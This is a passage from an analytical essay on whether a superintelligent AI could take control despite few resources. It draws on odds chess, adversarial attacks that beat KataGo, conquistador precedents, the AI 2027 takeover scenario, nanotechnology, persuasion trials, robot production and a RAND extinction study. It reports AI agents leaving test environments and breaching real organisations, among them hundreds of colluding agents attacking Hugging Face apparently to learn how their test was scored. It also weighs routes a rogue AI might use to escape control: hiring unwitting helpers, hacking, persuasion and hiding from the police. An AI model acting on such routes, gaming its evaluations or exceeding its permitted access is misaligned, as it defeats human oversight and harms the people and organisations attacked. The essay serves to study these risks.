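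Then the work slowed down. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's researchers next reanalyzed data that other scientists had published in 2022 from an experiment on virus-infected bacteria, and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. When they put the repeats into *E. coli*, those bacteria made the small molecules too. But they hadn't shown that the supposed enzyme works as one, that it uses these molecules, or that the system can edit genes. Amodei wrote on X that the company suspected a new mechanism for gene editing. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but preliminary, and didn't demonstrate gene editing.

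It is also unclear how much of the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his own unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The idea may therefore have reached Claude from his team, though Anthropic denies this.

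Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer some evidence for the company's side in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own report on the work. They say session records show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That is decent evidence of how Claude found the repeats, but it doesn't settle whether anything Claude had seen earlier made it more likely to stop at that gene, and outsiders can't easily check.

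If Mestre is right, the episode is weak evidence that an AI can make such discoveries by itself. If Anthropic is right, Claude did in less than a day a kind of analysis that the company says can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But it did this by reading DNA that other people had collected and sequenced, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Anthropic has built its own laboratory, so it evidently doesn't expect reading to be enough. Its researchers still had to find out what the new system does, and more copies of Claude wouldn't make the bacteria grow faster.

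## How far does intelligence make up for weaker resources?

A superintelligence that turned against people would probably start with no army, little money and only the computers it ran on, so its chances would depend on how far better thinking can make up for weaker resources. In most conflicts nobody can measure this, because the sides differ in skill, numbers and luck all at once. Chess is an exception because ratings measure skill, both sides normally start with the same pieces, and a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without one of them.

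### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that, like AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers run versions of it on the website Lichess that start every game without a knight, a rook or the queen. Ordinary programs play such games badly because they are built to assume that the opponent will reply as well as they would, and against those replies the game is already lost. The volunteers therefore trained networks specially for these games and describe them in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). According to the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, playing the best moves in these games matters much less than "creating and maintaining tension", and the program often has to give up a few more pawns to do it.

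Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports matches between chess programs and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) adds fast games against other leading grandmasters and a November 2025 event at which players had 90 minutes each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a third test, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore a version that gave up its queen for a knight.

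| What Leela gave up | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Mostly the same | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
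| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize. Two other grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried at the same speed, and none managed an even score. Felix Xie, an international master, came closest, losing 25–32.

The Elo formula also works in reverse, so a player who scores a share S of the points is performing 400 × log₁₀(S/(1 − S)) points above the opposition. In the slow games Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%, which put it 155 points above its opponents, at a performance rating of 2,321. Against the top-50 grandmasters it scored 75% and performed at 2,909, which is higher than anyone has ever been rated in slow chess. Leela moved at blitz speed in both cases, so the difference of nearly 600 points comes from the extra time its opponents had in the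 slow games. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, people usually play only about 500 points better in slow games than in fast ones, so an extra rook seems to be worth more to someone who has time to use it.

Even with time to think, people found it hard to beat Leela at rook odds. The five who won in Jerusalem all played with at least 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure, and some who played with over 90% accuracy lost. Leela kept the positions complicated until they overlooked something. The same page estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2,400 would break even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds, though the second figure rests on only two slow games. If titotal's 3,549 for Stockfish is a fair rating for a top program with all its pieces, playing without a rook lowers such a program's rating by more than a thousand points against people who can take their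 time.

So skill can make up for a lot of missing force, especially when the better-armed side has to hurry. The five winners in Jerusalem simplified the game, which leaves less room for tricks. A government with superior forces might also gain from slowing down and simplifying a conflict.

But these handicaps are small compared with the one an AI would face. On the usual scale, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Without a rook, Leela still has 87% of its opponent's force, and without the queen it has 77%. An AI on a server would start with far less than three-quarters of humanity's resources. A player with only a king can't win, however well they play, because a king can't give checkmate alone.

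Leela's versions have also had far more practice than anyone gets at taking over a country. By 6 December 2025 they had played just over a million games, and volunteers kept adjusting them between games. Their opponents could practise too. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, one player describes how he eventually beat the knight version with an old gambit.

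### A blind spot in Go

A superhuman player can also lose to a much weaker one who has found a flaw in its play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

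The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, and its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. Yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million continuations before each move, which can take over an hour a move even on a powerful home computer.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. A human player would see the danger much earlier.

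Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. This is the reverse of odds chess, where the superhuman side gives up material and often still wins.

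KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games (0.08% at first) from positions where the attack was already under way. After a few months, the original attacker could no longer beat it. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the KataGo developers' own, after another year of training. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick that involved getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Another attacker used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations a move.

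The second defence was an arms race in which the defender and an attacker took turns to improve over nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing that went into the defender, won 81% of its games. For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, which also lost to ring attacks. The defences generally made attacks take more computing or win less often, especially when the defender searched deeply, but did not stop them.

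These results should make us doubt that a superintelligence would have no exploitable weaknesses, since KataGo's average game gave no hint of this one. But the attackers could play as many games as they liked against an opponent that never changed during the attack, whereas a superintelligence might learn from a single loss. An AI company could give testers the same access to a copy of its model, but only before the model escaped its control. Professionals also used KataGo for years after its release in 2019, and no one noticed the flaw until a machine found it. A superintelligence might search for similar flaws in human institutions, though it couldn't practice thousands of times against an unchanging copy of a government.

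### Three conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, collected three historical cases in which the side with fewer resources apparently won. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized enough ports to give Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

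Kokotajlo was replying to people, including Grace, who he thought believed that an agent could take over the world only if it were more powerful than everyone else combined. He says he isn't a historian, and that the three cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

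The most common objection is that disease explains much of Cortés's and Pizarro's success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor, before Cortés besieged it. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, so it can't be strictly necessary. That is true, but Afonso's conquest was much more limited. The Portuguese held ports and used well-armed ships to control shipping, but they never ruled the interior of India. His success is therefore evidence only that a much smaller kind of victory is possible without disease.

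The other objection is that Cortés didn't win with only 500 men. By the end, about 98% of his army were native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. Some historians think the Tlaxcalans used Cortés at least as much as he used them. Kokotajlo can fairly answer that winning allies is a skill an AI might have. But then the example shows how a small group gathered resources, and is weak evidence about winning without them. Winning allies this way also depends on many people preferring the newcomer to their present rulers.

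It isn't clear that intelligence had much to do with it either. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs, but they had better weapons and more experience of distant conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave this exact order only a 20% chance. He also suspected that the Aztecs never considered that Cortés might kidnap their emperor. If so, Cortés won partly with a move his opponents hadn't foreseen, which is the kind of advantage Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have.

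Looking only at successful expeditions can also mislead us. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida. They had the same steel, horses and guns as Cortés's men, but found little food and few willing allies. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

### What stranded explorers lacked

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses Narváez's men as an example in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people dominate the planet mostly because they inherit skills that no individual could invent in a lifetime, and much less because of raw intelligence. He cites an experiment in which psychologists gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did little better than the chimps on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

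His best-known case is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860. On the way back, they ran out of food near a river where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. The Yandruwandha made flour from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it in ways that made it safe. The explorers left out some of these steps and grew weaker even though they ate large amounts of it. Burke and Wills died. John King, the only survivor of their small party, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

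Henrich's argument undermines Urban's chimp comparison because, if he is right, much of the gap between chimps and humans comes from what each generation learns from the last. The argument is less reassuring about AI. Unlike Burke and Wills, a machine trained on most of what people have written would have read about nardoo, as well as metallurgy, accounting and the failures of earlier expeditions.

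But Burke and Wills also had part of the recipe. They knew which plant to use and that they had to grind it. A written account often leaves out a step that its author does by habit, and the reader may not notice until something goes wrong. And reading can teach a machine only what people already know. To get far ahead of them, it would have to make discoveries faster than they do.

Copies of an AI would have an advantage over people here, because their developers could in principle transfer whatever one copy learned to all the others, without years of teaching and with little loss. Henrich thinks that a group's inventiveness depends heavily on its size and on how well its members learn from one another. On his view, a million closely connected copies might be formidable even if none were much cleverer than a good engineer.

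### The test scores of leaders

If intelligence brought power reliably, we might expect the most powerful people to be the most intelligent. Sweden has unusually good data on this because for decades its army tested nearly every young man on verbal, spatial, logical and technical problems and had a psychologist interview him.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer linked these records to later careers in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. He was in the top 5% on a measure that combined this score with his interview rating and height. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians also scored above the average, and above their own brothers. But both groups scored lower than doctors and lawyers, and Barak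 and Edelman relied on this gap in their argument about long-term goals.

The data are good evidence that a few extra points on a test bring little power by themselves, but weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor predictor of who earns the most because almost all of them are very tall, but a person of average height would still struggle to join them. Similarly, the Swedish executives and doctors had nearly the same kind of brain, went to similar schools and had the same number of hours in a day.

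The figures also reflect people's preferences. A surgeon may not want to run a company or stand for parliament, so we can't infer much from her score about how she would do if she tried. An AI that wanted power would try to get it. This removes one reason to doubt that much greater intelligence would bring power, but the Swedish figures can't show that it would, because the army never tested anyone far enough above the rest.

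### Defenders with AI of their own

Kaufman barred anyone he suspected of using a chess program from winning his $300 prize. A program would have made the contest easy, because even one somewhat weaker than Leela would almost always win with such a large material advantage. Leela can give odds to people because they make mistakes that programs don't.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar argument about AI takeover in July 2025, in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published in April. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone in the world's major cities with engineered diseases in 2030, then makes the diseases deadly with a chemical spray. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reprints Buterin's essay with Kokotajlo's comments.

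Buterin's main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. It also has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029, and he finds it implausible that the same world couldn't protect itself from infections. He thinks better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid tests by a factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so with these measures each case would lead to at most one new case, and an outbreak would stop growing.

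The three factors are rough guesses, and an engineered disease might evade some of the defences. Buterin admits that an all-out biological war would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks people don't need to stop an attack completely, because a good chance that it would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

He is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. At first, a superhuman bug-finder would help whoever had it, but if everybody had one, programmers could find the holes in their software before releasing it. He also wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, so that someone facing a superhuman persuader would have help from a slightly less capable AI. He says his defences also depend on local control of physical security, since they would fail if Consensus-1 already ran every police force.

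Kokotajlo agrees that a rival AI on our side could foil any particular attack if it prepared early enough, but he doubts there would be one. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or crush them, and he thinks friendly AIs six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another researcher, considers a six-month lag tolerable because equipping the world with factories and robots would take years. They disagree partly about how much of the contest depends on thought, since a small lead in intelligence matters less if building is slow.

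Having many rivals wouldn't help if none of them were on our side. Another commenter, Abram Demski, points out that in the scenario the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so the defenders would rely on their enemies to design their defences. The AIs could design faulty defences or leave out the most important ones. Davidson replies that human experts could list promising defences themselves and check the AI's list for suspicious gaps. Kokotajlo thinks such gaps would be easy to explain away, because experts rarely agree on what a company ought to be doing.

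Lukas Finnveden worries that several hostile AIs might agree to overthrow humanity and share what they took. Davidson asks why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. An AI that did could expose the rest, and people can back their promises with contracts and courts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have more trouble trusting one another. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover, because people seem unlikely to offer enough. He also thinks that once AIs were far cleverer than us, we might be unable to tell which of them was telling the truth.

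## Can a mind that starts as software gain control of the physical world?

A small lead in intelligence would matter far more if a program could quickly get things built. Writers who expect this have suggested that the program could design microscopic machines that copy themselves, persuade people to work for it, break into other computers or run factories full of robots. It could also combine these methods, but each needs different things to go right, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

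### Machines made of molecules

The fastest proposal is in Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, an AI learns to design proteins, the folded chains that carry out most functions in living cells. It orders its designs from commercial laboratories and finds someone to mix them. The mixture forms simple machines that follow instructions and build better machines. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could design the proteins.

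In 2008 designing the proteins looked like the hard part. Since 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most natural proteins well, and biologists now use AI to design proteins not found in nature. They still have to make many designs to find a few that work, and nobody has made a protein machine that goes on to build better machines. A defender could fairly say that these programs are narrow, and that Yudkowsky was writing about a mind that would know what to do next. But his scenario needs a long series of new chemical steps to work almost on the first try, and the limits on prediction apply to chemistry too.

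Eric Drexler, an engineer, popularised the idea of building with single molecules in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers" that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place and so could build almost any stable object, including more assemblers. In 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that an assembler would have to control every atom around a reaction, and that the fingers it needed to do this wouldn't all fit because they would be made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

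Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers like that. *grey goo is unlikely*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, mentions the same complaint, that Smalley invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it. Drexler's best evidence was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. When they argued again in 2003, in Chemical & Engineering News, Smalley answered that biology works in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Cells therefore prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that anything much stronger or faster than a cell is possible.

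Some ways of improving on cells look unpromising. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a microscopic machine can't keep one part of itself much hotter than another, so it couldn't melt its building material as most 3D printers do. A machine that contained a lot of a rare element would struggle to find enough to copy itself. Algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron.

Smalley's worry about sticky fingers turned out to be a real difficulty. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes what happened when the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to carry out a plan like Drexler's. ("Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny machines of diamond-like material.) The group's leading members, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory.

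One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which may pull the brick off too. The simulated tool failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one, although a later paper claimed the germanium tip would work reliably. If the tips of two tools met, they would tend to fuse.

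The group had only one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team worked on diamond for ten months and got a few poor images of the surface. It then switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used such instruments to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if it ever came. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

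The field has advanced since titotal's review. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, uses molecules fixed to a surface as tools, and moves the piece under construction to them with a microscope. Its paper *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. A month later, a second paper from the company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), reported adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the company's main papers, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

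So people can now do the first step, though on silicon, not diamond. *Teaching Atoms to Bond* notes that the company worked mostly at four degrees above absolute zero, on a perfectly clean surface in a vacuum. Speed is another problem. A tool that placed one atom a second would need more than 3,000 years to assemble the roughly 10¹¹ atoms in a bacterium. It could finish a machine of a million atoms in twelve days, but the smallest bacteria have over a thousand times as many atoms, and nobody knows whether a machine that simple could copy itself.

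Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the important question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a few years, since he thinks that is the situation we'll face. He guessed the chance was about 50%, but only 5% for a nanofactory made of diamond-like material. titotal thought the AIs would mostly be waiting for experiments, because human laboratory staff would work at human speed and people would first have to build any robotic laboratory. Kokotajlo answered that a specialised laboratory might take less than a year to build if the AIs had an obedient nation to help them. He admitted that he had made his number up, and said that as far as he could tell titotal had done the same.

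Kokotajlo concedes a lot by giving the AIs an obedient nation. titotal asked why AIs that could command such loyalty would need nanotechnology at all. If nanofactories require a country's worth of helpers, they can't explain how a program with no helpers would begin to gain control of the physical world.

### Following instructions in a laboratory

Until robots can do most laboratory work, an AI will need people to help it make something new. It would have a vast supply of helpers if it could turn anybody into a competent technician. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without guidance. Everybody could search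 the internet, and about half could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did a little better on most of the separate tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

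Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach skills such as keeping cells free of contamination better than text does. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since, so it is a poor guide to what a novice could do today. It is an even poorer guide to a superintelligence, which might watch every movement through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened. But the trial does support Henrich's point about Burke and Wills, because models that scored as well as experts on written biology tests couldn't reliably pass on the practical skill.

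But an AI with money could hire professionals instead of relying on novices. Professionals already have the skill and only need a reason to do the work.

### Getting people to help

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better than people at changing minds. In four experiments, 6,923 people exchanged text messages with a persuader without being told whether it was human. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

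Some of the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and others were selected by a tournament as the best of more than a thousand. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI models shifted it by a further 4.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. These debaters still lost to the AI by about four points.

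The models' advantage was mostly speed. They answered almost at once, with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters held the models to a debater's length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and it seemed to matter little whether the claims were true. Participants were also very bad at noticing which persuaders made false claims. The models beat the best people available by doing what people do, only faster, and showed no sign of the unrecognisable strategies that Yudkowsky expects.

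In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

But participants were only giving away pennies they had just received, and the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect on how much they gave. Participants had also chosen to take part and were paid for their time, and nobody was arguing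 the other side.

An AI that wanted lasting help would need to do more than win an argument. People already get this kind of help without superhuman abilities. Some swindlers spend months messaging strangers and persuade them to hand over their savings. Intelligence officers sometimes recruit people who think they are working for someone else. An AI could attempt this with thousands of people at the same time, without getting tired or mixing them up.

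But most of these people would have nothing the AI needed. Those who control something important are fewer and harder to reach, and some have been trained to expect such approaches. Every extra helper might also go to the police. The AI would run far less risk by paying people to do ordinary jobs they had no reason to question, such as assembling parts or renting a warehouse. But then it would need a lot of money, and some way to hold it while the law doesn't let machines own property.

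### Other people's computers

A program can act on other computers without human help, and in 2026 AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the attack in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

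Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar disclosure at the end of July. Anthropic had set up some tests wrongly, and its models had got into the systems of three real organisations. One model's malicious program ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that the American government had already placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking skills.

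This route has the strongest evidence that AI can already take the first step. Several AIs have now got out of their test environments and into somebody else's network, a possibility people used to debate. The attack on Hugging Face also supports Karnofsky's picture of many copies working together, since hundreds of agents cooperated without being asked to. Companies don't always notice quickly. Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April, so the company may have taken months to discover what had happened.

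But the companies had given the agents hacking tasks and the computing power to carry them out, and could switch them off. To stay free, a program would have to find other computers to run on, pay for them or use them secretly, and survive a search by people with AI of their own. None of these incidents put a factory or a power station under an AI's control.

Software can do physical damage. Around 2010 a program called Stuxnet wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

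Stopping a machine from a distance is much easier than making it do something new. Most machines do only one job, and need people to supply, clean and repair them. An AI that controlled every computer in a car factory could ruin the production line in an afternoon. To build something other than cars, it would need new tools and materials, and people willing to work there.

### Robots and factories

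Robots that could do those workers' jobs would remove most of this dependence. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* estimates how many robots the world makes. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière wrote the April 2026 report for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | About 16,000 | 6 months |
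| Four-legged | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled (mostly vacuum cleaners) | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robots have the fastest growth, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend because it starts from so few. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. The robots that are useful in industry are mostly arms, which are bolted to one spot.

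Even if better software enabled humanoid robots to do most manual jobs, somebody would still have to build them. A new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Other parts, such as cameras and batteries, are plentiful.

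Denain and Rivière looked at how industries have responded to sudden demand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The country still needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even though it was at war and the government was paying. If demand for robots took off at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. Billions of people do physical work, so even 15 million humanoids a year would replace only a small fraction of them annually.

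They assume that ordinary engineers and managers would be in charge, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligence might redesign the joints to need fewer gears, or find a quicker way to make them. But the first wave of robots would have to come from factories that people built. Making ten million a year would take about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 workers to build them and at least as many to run them, so nobody could do it in secret.

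After the first wave, growth could become very fast. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automatic factories could then copy themselves about once a year. They thought that nanotechnology, if it is ever built, could eventually copy itself in days or weeks.

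Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for automatic factories by another method. He started from tables of how much each American industry buys from all the others, such as the steel, electricity and machinery used to make trucks. He then estimated how quickly the economy could produce a second copy of itself if machines did all the labour, and found that output could double roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with him, this holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

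Suppose mines, power stations and factories worth $100 billion could build another $100 billion's worth in a year, and the total kept doubling every year. After two years they would be worth $400 billion, which is small compared with the world economy. After ten years they would be worth more than $100 trillion. Whoever controlled this growth would eventually have overwhelming power, but everyone else would have several years to see it coming.

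Vasco Grilo (2026), who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Binder's analysis shows such an explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes that machines can do all the work, which is the part in doubt. It also leaves open who would be in control. People would have to pay for the first factories and allow them to spread, so this route is closer to the gradual handover that Alexander finds most plausible than to Urban's story.

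### Control and extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation that often works on national security, published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, one of its researchers, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports the conclusions. The researchers found that it would be possible, but extremely difficult, for AI to cause human extinction. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to kill everyone, and pandemics a bigger threat. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI research but wants stronger safety measures.

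RAND also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to want to do it, control important physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running once people were gone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable couldn't kill everybody at first because it couldn't yet keep itself running without them.

These findings reveal little about whether an AI could take control, which may be much easier than killing everyone. One commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that an AI that had gained control of people could make them build whatever it needed and would have billions of years to decide their fate. Living in scattered places might help people survive a sudden catastrophe, but it wouldn't protect them from a lasting ruler.

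Until robots can mine, build and repair without us, an AI that wants power has to keep large numbers of people working for it, and some of them will be able to stop. The commenter is right about what would follow once an AI had won, but his argument starts after that point.
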